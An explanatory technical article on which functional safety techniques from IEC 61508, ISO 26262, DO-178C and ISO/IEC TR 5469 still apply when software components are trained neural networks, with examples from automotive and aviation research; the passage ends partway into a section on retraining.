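# Which functional safety techniques still work when software is learned instead of written by hand

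## How safety standards assure hand-written software, and what learning changes

Functional safety is the part of a product's safety that depends on its electronic and software functions working correctly. A press too weak to crush a hand is safe by design without such functions, but a strong press with a light sensor that stops it when a hand comes near is safe only as long as the sensor and its program work.

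Engineers assure safety-related software using standards such as IEC 61508 for industry in general, ISO 26262 for road vehicles, and DO-178C for aircraft software. These standards contain techniques for keeping software faults from harming people, such as reviews, coding rules, tests and failure analyses. Most of these techniques rest on the assumption that people wrote the software from a specification and can read the result. A neural network fits that assumption badly because it gets its behaviour from training on data. In 2024 ISO and IEC published a technical report on the problem, TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards also published as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). At that time, the mature functional safety standards did not cover AI, and some prohibited it.

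A car's automatic emergency brake might use a camera that sends images to a neural network, which outputs the position of each pedestrian in view. Hand-written code then works out whether the car is about to hit someone and, if so, applies the brakes. IEC 61508 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, here the moving car. It defines a safety function as one whose purpose is to reach or keep a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event, here a collision with a pedestrian. The brake also introduces a hazard, because if the car stops hard for a pedestrian who is not there, a vehicle behind may hit it.

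### Random and systematic failures

The emergency brake can have random hardware failures or systematic failures. Random hardware failures, such as a corroded connector or a flipped memory cell, come from physical wear or disturbance. Engineers can count them across many identical parts and state a rate per hour. IEC 61508 ties a systematic failure to a definite cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove. For example, if a programmer enters a distance in feet where the rest of the code uses metres, every car of that model has the same fault and brakes late whenever the same situation comes up.

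Software does not wear out, so all of its own failures are systematic. While safety functions consisted of hardware alone, engineers worried mainly about random failures. As programs took over, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, attention moved to mistakes in design and development. The aviation term for such a mistake is "development error", which EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), a memorandum from the European aviation regulator, defines as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. An error may cause a failure but is not itself a failure, and it can remain in a program for years before an input triggers it.

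### Why rigour stands in for a failure rate

The standards set numerical limits for random hardware failures. *Chapter 2. Concepts and Requirements*, a set of teaching slides on IEC 61508 by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives the ranges for safety functions in frequent or continuous use. At SIL 1, the lowest safety integrity level, the hardware may fail dangerously between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ times per hour. Each further level is ten times stricter, and the range at SIL 4 is 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸. A SIL 2 function must fail dangerously less than once in a hundred years.

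The software in the same function has to reach the same level, but its developers do this by choosing suitable techniques from checklists. These cover how to write the specification, how to structure the design, which programming language to use and which kinds of test to run. Lundteigen and Rausand explain that a reliability target alone would not be enough, because such targets mainly cover hardware, while real systems also suffer from specification errors, programming errors and mistakes made during installation or maintenance. Rapita Systems, a company in the avionics software business, says in its web page *Introduction to DO-178C* that there is no agreed way to calculate how often design errors will cause a failure.

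Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an aircraft failure condition that would kill several people must have a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. Engineers can look for design errors in a simple system by testing it exhaustively and inspecting it directly. For a complex system, exhaustive testing is impossible because nobody can determine all the states the system may enter, or impractical because there are too many tests to run. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors. This work must be more rigorous when the possible outcome is worse.

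Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, found that ISO 26262 rests on the same idea, which they stated as the principle that developing software with enough rigour reduces the remaining risk from software failure to an acceptable level. Nobody measures that remaining risk directly. Engineers infer how the software will behave from how it was developed, and specialists disagree about how to describe this inference. In *Comment-Response Document 2016-07* (2017), EASA held that for development errors the target "extremely improbable" becomes a level of confidence in the development process, and it proposed guidance along those lines. Airbus objected that assigning a level of rigour is not a safety objective. EASA kept its view but withdrew the text as too controversial. An individual commenter added that a strict level of rigour does not lower the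 rate at which parts fail, and that one development error can defeat several identical redundant systems at once even when none of them has broken.

So a high integrity level is a reason for confidence only to the extent that the reviews, tests and other techniques behind it would have caught the mistakes that matter. Carrying out a technique that cannot find mistakes in a neural network adds paperwork but doesn't justify more confidence in the network.

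### Three standards and one V

ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 for road vehicles, while DO-178C developed separately in aviation. The standards use different labels and differ in how they translate the required rigour into specific instructions.

| | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 | DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | industry in general | road vehicles | aircraft software |
| Integrity levels, mildest to strictest | SIL 1 to 4 | ASIL A to D | DAL D to A |
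| Basis of the level | risk analysis of the installation | hazard analysis and risk assessment of the vehicle function | severity of the failure condition, from minor to catastrophic |
| Form of the software requirements | checklists of techniques | tables of methods, graded by ASIL | objectives, activities and the evidence that shows success |

The description of DO-178C in the last row comes from the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, the circular that covers its use in certification. Below the mildest level, both ISO 26262 and the aviation scheme have a category for functions that don't affect safety.

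*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) reproduces one of the automotive standard's tables on how software should handle errors it has detected. The standard recommends graceful degradation, which means falling back to a reduced service, at ASIL A and B, and strongly recommends it at C and D. It makes no recommendation about independent parallel redundancy at A and B, recommends it at C, and strongly recommends it at D. Dozens of such entries make up the software part of the standard.

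Engineers usually draw the development process as a V. Work starts at the top left with the hazard analysis, which leads to safety goals such as "the car brakes for a pedestrian in its path". Developers refine each goal into functional requirements, then technical ones, then requirements on hardware and software. They then design the software architecture and its individual units, and write the code at the bottom of the V. At every step down, reviewers check the more detailed description against the one above it. The right side of the V, read upward, consists of tests, first of single units, then of units in combination, and then of the complete software against its safety requirements. The written result is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use. An assessor can use it to trace a piece of code back to the hazard that made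 the code necessary.

Salay and Czarnecki group the methods in ISO 26262 by how they deal with faults. Good design and coding practices prevent faults, verification and testing find them so that someone can fix them, and fault tolerance keeps the remaining ones from causing failures. Salay and Czarnecki regard verification and testing as the core of the scheme. Both need something to check against, which the left side of the V provides on the assumption that each level has a complete specification.

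### What a neural network is made of

A neural network in a car is a short, simple program and a very large table of numbers. The program computes a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, which for the first layer is the pixels of the image, and computes f(Wx + b). It multiplies the inputs by the weights W, adds the offsets b, and applies a fixed function f, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the input to the next layer, and the last layer outputs the list of pedestrian positions.

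An algorithm, not an engineer, sets the weights and offsets, which are called parameters. Engineers collect images in which people have marked the pedestrians, run the network on them, and measure how far its output is from the marks. The algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to shrink the difference. After many rounds, the engineers stop and copy the final parameters into the car. The inference code, which runs the trained network in the car, is ordinary software that somebody wrote or a tool generated.

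The inference code contains nothing specific to pedestrians, and with other parameters the same code will sort parcels. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki therefore treat the layers and their connections as a generic execution layer, because training implements the required function. TR 5469 similarly compares a model without its parameters to a software library or a compiler, and notes that the principles of IEC 61508 can often be applied to it as to any other code. The chips are also familiar to safety engineers, since they suffer random hardware failures like any others.

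Parameters are harder to assure. When engineers set them by hand, as they can for a simple linear formula, the parameters reflect knowledge that an assessor can examine, and the existing life cycle applies. It also applies to learned parameters that people can analyse and verify afterwards, but they usually cannot do this for neural networks. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* makes the same distinction in aviation, describing a large network as thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic that nobody can trace to higher-level requirements. Conventional methods still apply to the software and hardware that run the network, but they can only show that the car executes the network faithfully, not that it is the right network.

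### How learned parameters differ from code

The most basic difference is that learned software lacks a complete specification. The requirement "detect pedestrians" is easy to write down and trace to a hazard, but no one can turn it into rules that identify the pedestrians in every image, including a half-hidden child. Training images take the place of those rules. Unlike a specification, which also covers cases nobody has listed, a training set is only a list of cases. It is not guaranteed to represent real street conditions, and dangerous situations are often rare in it.

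The parameters also contain no logic that a person can read. When hand-written code makes a wrong decision, a programmer can step back through it and find the line responsible. Some learned models can be inspected in a similar way. In a Bayesian network that models weather, for example, a node may stand for "temperature" or "precipitation type". The weights of a neural network are numbers with no such labels.

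Hand-written software has bugs and so, in a sense, an error rate, but its developers work by finding faults and repairing them. Developers of a network measure how often it is wrong on test images and release it with an error rate above zero. This rate is only a statistical estimate, and Salay and colleagues point out that even an accurate one may not match what a particular car meets on the road. Most such networks are deterministic: given the same image, the same parameters produce the same output. A missed pedestrian is therefore a systematic failure, unlike the random failure of a connector. It looks random only because the car's camera hardly ever captures the same image twice.

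ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, but a detector that misses someone in fog may be working as its developers built it, so arguably nothing has failed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by the limits of a function that is working as intended. In 2018, when ISO 21448 was still in development, Salay and Czarnecki observed that it addressed hazard analysis and vehicle tests but set no requirements for the software process.

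A programmer who corrects one line can usually say what else the change may affect, but the effects of retraining are harder to predict. Training the detector again, even on the same images, can produce parameters with a quite different structure, because the algorithm may settle on another of many roughly equivalent solutions. Extra images of cyclists, added to deal with one hazard, may alter how the network treats wheelchairs. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) conclude in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* that the common practice of tuning an already trained network for a new task changes its weights, so earlier proofs and validations no longer apply.

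### Three questions for every technique

An assessor can at least examine a network that stays the same after release, which the FAA roadmap calls "learned" AI. "Learning" AI keeps changing in operation, so no one can approve each version beforehand, and the FAA regards it as a matter for research. The example classification in TR 5469 allows for learning in use only where the AI has no part in a safety function and cannot affect one. The comparison of techniques therefore covers components whose parameters are frozen. Even with frozen parameters, a new season or a replacement camera can bring images unlike those in the training set, a difference known as distribution shift.

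For a frozen component, the value of a technique depends on what it is evidence of, what it assumes about the software, and whether that assumption holds for the inference code and for the parameters. A technique carries over if it still gives the same evidence. It carries over in part if it gives that evidence only for some elements, or only after adaptation. It breaks if it no longer gives that evidence.

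Under ISO 26262, programmers should not use one variable name for several things. Following this rule is evidence that a reader will not mistake one quantity for another, but only if the software has names and readers. The rule is as useful for the code that runs the pedestrian detector as for any other code. It does not apply to the parameters, which have no names or readers and contain everything the detector has learned about pedestrians.

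## What line-by-line reviews of the standards found

A few researchers have gone through whole lists of entries like the rule on variable names and judged whether each one still makes sense for a learned component. None of them applied the techniques to a real network and counted the faults found, so the results depend heavily on what each reviewer took "applicable" to mean.

### How much of the automotive list survives

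In their 2017 analysis, Salay and colleagues counted 75 techniques in Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software development. Of these, 34 concern single software units and the rest concern the architecture that connects them. They assumed that engineers would use machine learning only inside a unit and would program everything around it. They advised against the alternative of training one network to steer directly from camera images, because such a network has no stable division into parts that an assessor could examine.

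One review classed each unit-level technique as usable as it stood, usable after adaptation, or meaningless for a trained model. Testing at the boundary values of an input range was usable, like most techniques that treat the unit as a black box. Fault injection, in which engineers damage a component on purpose to see what happens, was also usable, because they can cut a network's connections or change its weights at random. A walk-through, in which colleagues step through a program together, would need adapting. The rule on variable names had no counterpart in a trained model.

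About 40% of the unit-level techniques had no counterpart for learned software, and this share hardly depended on how strongly ISO 26262 recommends them. Many of the strongly recommended techniques were directly usable, but most of those belonged to the lower integrity levels, where a failure would do less harm.

The largest block among the 34 is a table of ten rules for unit design, such as avoiding recursion and limiting pointers. Salay and Czarnecki judged the whole table not applicable when they reviewed the standard again in 2018. The rules suit languages like C, in which a program is a sequence of instructions that change stored values. They also fit badly with other mature styles of programming, such as functional and logic programming, so part of the mismatch is unrelated to learning.

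Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard should state what each technique is for. For example, it could replace the rule on variable names with a requirement to use any accepted technique that makes an implementation clearer. That wording would cover a neural network, but it would help an assessor only if the field had accepted techniques for making networks clearer. A year later, Salay and Czarnecki still described a lack of generally accepted design principles for learned components.

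### Scoring the loss of a specification and of readable logic

The 2018 report covers 83 methods. The extra eight are probably the topics for coding guidelines, which would bring the earlier count to exactly that number. This time Salay and Czarnecki worked out how much of the standard's verification and testing would remain if a component lacked either a specification or logic that people can read. Verification here means checking a design or its code by reading and analysis, while testing means running it. For each ASIL, written a, they computed a score:

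S(a) = Σ C(m) · R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

Both sums run over all methods m of one type. C(m) is 1 if engineers can still use the method and 0 otherwise. R(m, a) is the weight of the standard's recommendation at ASIL a, 1 for recommended and 2 for highly recommended. Suppose a list has two highly recommended methods and one recommended method, for a total weight of 5. If only one of the highly recommended methods remains usable, the score is 2/5, or 0.40. The scores differed very little across the four ASILs, and Salay and Czarnecki averaged them.

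| What the component lacks | Verification that remains | Testing that remains |
|---|---|---|
| a specification, though its logic is readable | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| readable logic, though it has a specification | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A tester needs to know the right answer for each input, but not how the program reached it. Unreadable logic therefore has almost no effect on testing, while a missing specification rules out about half of it. Both problems weaken verification, but unreadable logic does more damage because inspections and walk-throughs depend on people understanding what they read. If a program is readable but has no specification, reviewers can still find some faults. Salay and Czarnecki note that anyone stepping through a pedestrian classifier could spot bad logic, since everybody is an expert at recognising pedestrians.

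A neural pedestrian detector lacks both things. The report gives no score for that case, but the published scores limit what it could be. A method that works without either must also work when only one is missing, so between 0 and 0.26 of verification can remain. For testing, the two separate losses are 0.48 and 0.03, so about half remains (at least 0.49).

The half of the techniques that still apply are less useful than they appear. The 0.97 for testing is possible only if Salay and Czarnecki counted most of the structural coverage metrics, which measure how much of a program's code the tests have run, as usable. Elsewhere in the same report, they describe these metrics as not directly applicable to learned components. ISO 26262 also treats every failed test as serious at every ASIL, so developers who accept an error rate above zero can run the recommended tests but cannot meet the expectation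 that all of them pass.

To fill the gaps, Salay and Czarnecki wrote 12 new requirements, mostly about data, training and the choice of model. One would require developers to show that they need machine learning before using it. For example, a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids pedestrians, and "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can be specified precisely and programmed using radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). The car would need to know which obstacle was a person only if it had to choose which of two to hit.

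### Why TR 5469 accepts far more techniques

Annex A of TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces in full, gives a much more favourable picture. It goes through the technique tables of IEC 61508-3, the software part of that standard, in 19 tables of its own with roughly 150 rows. About two thirds of the rows accept the technique for AI elements without reservation, and only one rejects a technique outright. These are some of the more informative rows:

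| Technique in IEC 61508-3 | Interpretation in TR 5469 |
|---|---|
| Tracing system safety requirements to software safety requirements | as usual for general-purpose elements; sometimes difficult for the model, because it is hard to define every case, such as a person in a wheelchair |
| Stateless or limited-state design | not appropriate |
| Artificial intelligence for fault correction | under review |
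| Graceful degradation | possible when an output becomes less certain |
| Strongly typed language, language subset | applicable to libraries, very difficult for models |
| Certified tools | difficult for training, which typically uses off-the-shelf software; a certified tool exists for preparing a trained model for use |
| Probabilistic testing | applicable, with a defined target probability and test set |
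| Equivalence classes and input partition testing | applicable |
| 100% structural coverage | applicable to libraries and to the code describing the model, but less informative than in traditional code |
| Formal proof | possible to some extent, hardly for the whole application |
| Limit on module size | applicable if it limits nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code |
| Fault tree analysis | applicable, and should also consider how engineers handle the data |

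Much of the difference from Salay's results comes from what the reviewers counted as AI. Salay and colleagues looked only at the trained model, while Annex A also covers the ordinary code in the libraries that carry out the network's calculations and in the software that runs it on the chip. The two reviews largely agree about the model itself, since the annex describes coding standards as very difficult to apply to it.

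The lists of techniques also differ. IEC 61508-3 includes many techniques for timing, architecture and configuration management that do not depend on how a unit was produced. The 40% in the automotive review is a share of unit-level techniques only, and the unit level is where a learned component differs most from ordinary code.

A note at the start of Annex A also restricts the annex to elements that developers can already build and review under existing functional safety standards. The main text of TR 5469 says that C++ libraries can meet this condition, while deep learning models more likely cannot. So the high acceptance rate is partly a result of this restriction. A developer who relies on an "applicable" row to justify a trained pedestrian detector is probably using the annex outside its scope.

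### Does "applicable" mean equal evidence?

Some of the techniques listed in the standards still work when software is learned. IEC 61508-3 lists error-detecting codes, which add check digits to stored data so that the computer can detect a flipped bit. They work the same way whether the data is a brake setting or a network's weight. Analysis of the longest time a program can take also still works. Deep networks typically have no branching statements, so an object detector performs much the same calculations on an empty road as on a crowded one, and its running time may be easier to predict than that of ordinary code.

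Other rows are true only in a weak sense. The annex accepts semi-formal methods, such as block diagrams with defined symbols, because "just about every ML paper" uses them to describe a network's architecture. A block diagram of hand-written control software shows an assessor what decides when the brakes come on, but a diagram of a neural network shows only the order of its layers, not the behaviour required of it.

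Equivalence classes have a similar problem, although the annex accepts them without comment. A tester divides the possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and tries a few from each group. If the code handles all speeds between 30 and 50 km/h in the same branch, a test at 40 is good evidence about 41. A tester could also group images under a label such as "adult crossing in daylight", but nothing in the network guarantees that it treats them alike. It may detect one adult and miss another in a slightly different coat. The technique carries over in part, because grouping still helps ensure that the test set contains every kind of scene, but a passed test is much weaker evidence about the rest of the group.

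Traceability appears in many rows, usually as applicable. Developers can link a requirement to an architecture, a test plan and a later change. But all these links start from the safety requirements, and the annex states in its first table that these can be hard to define for a model.

The annex lists only one technique, stateless design, as inappropriate, and gives no reason. A stateless design keeps no memory between cycles, so its output depends only on the current input. The rejection is puzzling because a frozen detector that handles each image separately fits that description. It would make more sense for networks that carry information from one frame to the next, but there is little reason to apply it to all AI elements.

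Some of the wording also looks copied between rows. For example, the warning that tests may not cover the input space adequately appears beside limits on module size, which involve no testing. The annex is useful as a first sorting of the techniques, but it does not establish how much confidence each one can still justify.

### How a neural network can meet aviation's level D

The most favourable review, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022), concluded that a frozen neural network can meet every applicable objective of the aviation standard DO-178C at level D. This level is for software whose failure would have only minor effects. It has 26 objectives, compared with 62 at level C, 69 at B and 71 at A, according to *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace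 Software Development* (2025).

Dmitriev and colleagues reviewed the development and verification objectives one by one, and their result depends on how they classify the network. DO-178C distinguishes high-level requirements, which state what the software must do, from low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code directly from them. The researchers propose training the network before the software process begins, then treating the finished model as a set of low-level requirements. A network consists of simple arithmetic, so a programmer can turn it into code. The text the developers used to train the network serves as the high-level requirements.

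At level D, DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements, so developers don't have to trace them, review them for accuracy or show that tests cover them. Developers mainly have to test the finished program against the high-level requirements, under normal and abnormal conditions, and check that it works on the target computer. These tasks don't require reading the software, so a neural network causes no special difficulty.

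This arrangement has a precedent in DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development, in which engineers describe the software's behaviour in a model and produce code from it. But DO-178C also has a category for parameter data, such as configuration tables, and an objective that this data be correct and complete applies even at level D. To meet it, developers would have to verify all the behaviour that the data produces. Dmitriev and colleagues considered this impossible for a large network, so they decided against that category. The same weights, with the same tests, would therefore fail level D if classified as parameter data but pass if classified as low-level requirements.

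Above level D the approach stops working. Developers would have to trace the network's parameters to functions and show that tests cover the requirements the model expresses, and Dmitriev and colleagues regard both as unachievable. Developers could reach the required structural coverage, but it would mean little, since one randomly chosen input can run all of a network's code. The paper makes a reasonable case for using networks where a failure matters little, but it gives no reason to expect that more of the same work would meet the requirements of a more demanding level.

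### What later reviews have added

Newer papers have mostly taken other approaches, and nobody seems to have repeated the automotive scoring with current techniques. *Bridging the Gap between ISO 26262 and Machine Learning* (Serna, Diemert and colleagues, 2020) starts from the machine-learning literature and assigns its methods to the phases of the V-model. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) still cites Salay and colleagues for the analysis of ISO 26262.

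*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) also examines DO-178C and reaches much the same conclusion about traceability as Dmitriev and colleagues, that no low-level design links the requirements to the weights. It adds that AI systems may give different outputs for the same input, which is true of systems that choose their outputs partly at random, such as many chatbots, but not of most detectors with frozen weights.

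Other researchers no longer measure methods against the old lists. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) compares a single method with the objectives that EASA has drafted for learned components. One objective requires developers to put a limit on how much worse a network may perform on new inputs than on its training data. Statistical theory usually gives limits too loose to be useful for large networks. The Safety Nets method instead checks the network at every point of a finite grid of inputs, which gives an exact answer for that grid. This is much stronger evidence than a sample of tests, but it works only when there are few enough inputs to check them all, which excludes camera images because they have far too many possible combinations of pixels.

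### The row in IEC 61508 that advises against AI

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-3 lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" among its techniques for software architecture. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, summarises the advice as neutral at SIL 1 and not recommended above it. The post applies this to AI in general, but the entry is about using AI to correct faults, which is different from using a network to detect people for an emergency stop. The entry shows that the committee distrusted AI, but it is weak evidence that the standard rules out every learned component.

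The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes the row as under review for future editions. The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page. National committees voted on a draft of Part 3, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), between February and May 2025. The guide to selecting techniques is still a binding annex in that draft. Voting on the final text closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026). IEC's list of the main changes to Part 3 includes regression testing and support tools but does not mention AI.

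The change on AI is in Part 1 of IEC 61508, which contains the general requirements. Under the draft scope published by BSI, the British standards body, IEC 61508 applies on its own if existing methods are enough to assure the software. If developers need additional methods, the extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440 also apply.

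## Code review, coding rules, tool qualification and change control

Inference code is the part of a learned system for which existing methods come closest to being enough. Engineers have long based much of their confidence in software on the program text, which colleagues read, coding rules restrict, analysis tools search for errors, and trusted compilers translate. These techniques often suit inference code better than they suit ordinary programs, but an assessor can learn about the parameters from only a few of them.

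### Reading the code

In an inspection, colleagues use a list of typical mistakes to check a program against its specification. Inspections and walk-throughs can both catch a misunderstood requirement or a forgotten case, even one that nobody thought to test.

Inference code is easy to read because it repeats a few operations. One of the most common is convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across an image and adds up the products at each position. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, includes a working version in about a dozen lines of C. It has four nested loops around one multiplication and one addition, and a reviewer can check by hand that the loops never read past the edge of the image. The versions that chip makers tune for speed are more complex, and outsiders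 often cannot inspect them.

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network that estimates a helicopter's weight at take-off. No sensor on board measures this, so the network infers it from 14 flight measurements, such as speed and engine power, over 25 time steps. The team, from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, inspected the design of the algorithm against the description of the trained network. They checked the weights with a checksum, which reveals a damaged file, and confirmed that their combined size stayed under a limit. Neither check can show that a learned weight is wrong, because nobody knows what the right value would be, so inspection still works for the inference code but not for the parameters.

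### Coding rules, fixed memory and static analysis

A language subset excludes the features of a programming language that often lead to mistakes or make a program hard to analyse. IEC 61508-3 has rules on pointers and recursion much like those of ISO 26262. It also recommends against creating variables while the program runs, because a program that reserves all its memory at the start cannot run out later.

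A neural network meets these rules with little effort because developers know the size of every layer before they compile the program. The ACETONE framework generates C code from the description of a trained network. *ACETONE*, the paper that introduced it, lists traceability and predictable timing as the framework's aims. *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues, 2026) shows that the generated program runs the layers one after another in a fixed order. Each layer writes its result to a fixed-size array, which the next layer reads. Coding rules and fixed memory allocation therefore still work for the inference code, but they have no meaning for the parameters, which are already a fixed block of data.

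Static analysis tools examine a program without running it. They find variables that the program reads before setting, code that can never run, and sums that can grow too large for the number format. Inference code has few places for such faults, so it passes easily, and a clean result is weak evidence of how the network will behave.

Overflow is an exception, because whether a sum grows too large depends on the weights. In the helicopter network, some intermediate values had no upper limit. Valot and colleagues replaced the functions responsible with ones that clip values to the range 0 to 1. They then calculated the widest range that each layer could produce and showed that it fitted the number format. This replacement changes what the network computes, so developers may have to train it further to recover its accuracy. Static analysis therefore still works in part for parameters, because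 it can rule out an arithmetic failure, but proofs about the network's behaviour need other methods.

### Worst-case execution time

An emergency braking system must recognise a pedestrian in time to stop, so engineers need an upper limit on how long its program can take to run. This limit is easier to find for inference code than for most programs, because inference loops usually run a fixed number of times. Developers have used this regularity for years. For example, *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) presented a toolchain that turned trained networks into C code suitable for static timing analysis.

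Aït-Aïssa and colleagues used the timing tool OTAWA to compute such limits for an image network modelled on GoogLeNet. On one processor core, the limit was 29 billion clock cycles, 83% of them from two convolution layers. Spreading the work over four cores lowered the limit by only 8%, because those two layers could not run in parallel with anything else. In the part of the network that could run in parallel, the calculated limit fell by 46%, but the time measured on a real four-core chip fell by 31%. The researchers attributed the difference to cores waiting for one another before exchanging data.

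OTAWA has no model of that four-core chip, so they calculated the limits for a different processor. They also used a margin to allow for cores slowing each other down by competing for memory, instead of studying the effect in detail. The software side of the timing problem is easy for a neural network, but the hardware side can be harder than usual. Cima and colleagues estimate that a detector processing six 12-megapixel images a second needs about 10 trillion operations per second. During their project in 2020 and 2021, ordinary processors with certification evidence were too slow. Graphics processors were fast enough, but their makers treated how the chips divide up work as a trade secret. In 2026 Aït-Aïssa and colleagues still described aviation as not ready for dedicated accelerators.

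Timing analysis still works for small networks on well-understood processors. If the loops run a fixed number of times, the result also stays valid after retraining, because multiplying by a different weight takes no longer. For a large camera network, the analysis depends on what the chip maker will disclose.

### Qualified generators and the gap before them

Tool qualification still works for the inference code. It is needed because a faulty tool, such as a compiler, can put an error into a correct program. DO-178C requires developers to qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output as the standard prescribes. Its companion document, DO-330, explains how. The helicopter team used a code generator qualified under DO-330, so they did not have to test the generated code against its detailed design or repeat the checks on its control and data flow.

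A qualified code generator guarantees only that its code matches the description it was given. For hand-written software, that description is the program or model that engineers reviewed. For a neural network, developers train the network in a framework such as PyTorch, export it to an exchange format, usually ONNX, generate or write code from the exported file, and compile that code for the target chip. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) accepts treating this export and import as a black box for mainstream products, but considers doing so a blocking point for highly critical ones.

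A network can change along this route in several ways. Two programs may both have an operation called "convolution" but handle the edges of an image differently, or use different defaults for the same setting. The order of additions can also change the result, because computers round after each one, so (a + b) + c may differ slightly from a + (b + c).

Quantisation deliberately changes the network by replacing 32-bit floating-point numbers with smaller integers, which take less memory and are faster to process on many chips. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the developers allow 8 bits, the available values are 2/255, or about 0.0078, apart. A weight of 0.5 then becomes 0.502. One such error is harmless, but a large network contains millions. Cima and colleagues advise developers to simulate quantisation during training, so that the network they evaluate already includes its effects.

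### How close is close enough?

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) uses the accuracy requirements to limit how far a deployed network's outputs may differ from those of the trained network. Suppose the trained network's average error on test data is 0.053 and the requirement allows 0.07. If the deployed network's outputs never differ from the trained network's by more than 0.017, its average error on the same data cannot exceed 0.07. Engineers calculate this margin for every accuracy measure in the requirements and apply the smallest.

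The smallest margin for an earlier version of the helicopter network was 0.008. The researchers compared several number formats with the trained network on 4,288 samples. The first format in the table ran on an embedded processor and the others on a server.

| Number format | Largest difference from the trained network | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | yes |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | yes |
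| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | yes |
| bfloat16, a shortened 32-bit format | 0.02 | no |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | no |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | no |

Code that ACETONE generated for a second network, which estimates loads on an aircraft, also stayed within 0.0000007. These results strongly support 32-bit code, but the 0.008 margin is less secure because its formula uses the network's average signed error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Using this average is safe only if the rounding differences are unrelated to the network's own errors. If they always made those errors worse, the margin would have to be about 0.003, and the 16-bit floating-point version would be right at the limit.

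The 2026 helicopter paper set a stricter rule, requiring the deployed network's output to match the trained network's bit for bit. Eight of nine combinations of chip, compiler and number format met it on the test data. The ninth failed because the compiler had merged multiplications and additions into single instructions, which round once instead of twice. A stricter compiler setting fixed the problem.

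Both papers tested networks that output a single number. A pedestrian detector also makes yes-or-no decisions, and a tiny numerical difference can push a detection below the threshold for braking. Valot and colleagues extended their formulas to object detection but did not test them on a detector. Numerical comparison is a good new technique for checking the step from model to code, but without a proof it covers only the inputs tested.

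According to the 2025 paper, ONNX does not define what should happen when a result is too large for its number format, and some of its operator definitions lack critical details. A working group called SONNX is writing a stricter, safety-related profile. Jenn's 2026 talk, *SONNX*, describes the purpose as providing precise, unambiguous rules for interpreting a model. Critical Software, a company in the group, is working on formal definitions of the operators. A related project, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, applies formal verification to a small set of them.

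The helicopter team decided against SONNX, even though Valot co-wrote the paper that presents it. They objected that few people in machine learning use the format, and that prescribing the exact algorithm for each operator prevents developers from tuning it to a particular chip. The second objection matters more for a camera network, which must run fast, than for a weight estimator, which can run more slowly.

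### Can testing the network replace qualifying the training tools?

Training tools are much harder to qualify than code generators. According to Cima and colleagues, the TensorFlow framework contained more than 9,500 C++ files and 3,000 Python files in April 2021. It ran on top of closed-source graphics drivers, and the whole stack often ran on cloud servers. It may be impossible to qualify all of this to the standard required of a tool that could insert an error into aircraft software.

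Cima and colleagues suggest a way round it. The usual statistical limits on the gap between a network's performance on training data and on new inputs do not depend on how the training program arrived at the weights. Developers could therefore measure the finished network on its final hardware and largely ignore faults in the tools. One classical limit on the gap is

√((d · log(2n/d) + log(1/δ)) / n)

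where n is the number of training examples, δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong, and d measures how many different functions the network could represent. For neural networks, d tends to grow faster than the number of parameters. Even if it were only equal to the 100 million parameters of a typical large detector, guaranteeing a gap below five percentage points would take about 360 billion images.

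In practice, the evidence has to come from a separate test set. Testing catches many tool faults, because a bug that makes the network less accurate overall will lower its score, but it does not help with a bug that affects rare cases. For example, a loading script might silently drop every image in an unusual file format that one supplier used for all its night scenes. If the same script prepares the test set, those scenes will be missing there too, and the score will not show the problem. A compiler's output can be compared with the source code, but there is no correct set of weights to compare with the output of training. Tool qualification does not work for the training tools, and testing can replace it only for errors common enough to show up in independently prepared test data.

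### Changing code and retraining a network

When programmers change a function, they trace which other parts of the program call it or use its data. They use this impact analysis to decide what to test again. They also rerun older tests, called regression tests, in case they missed a connection.

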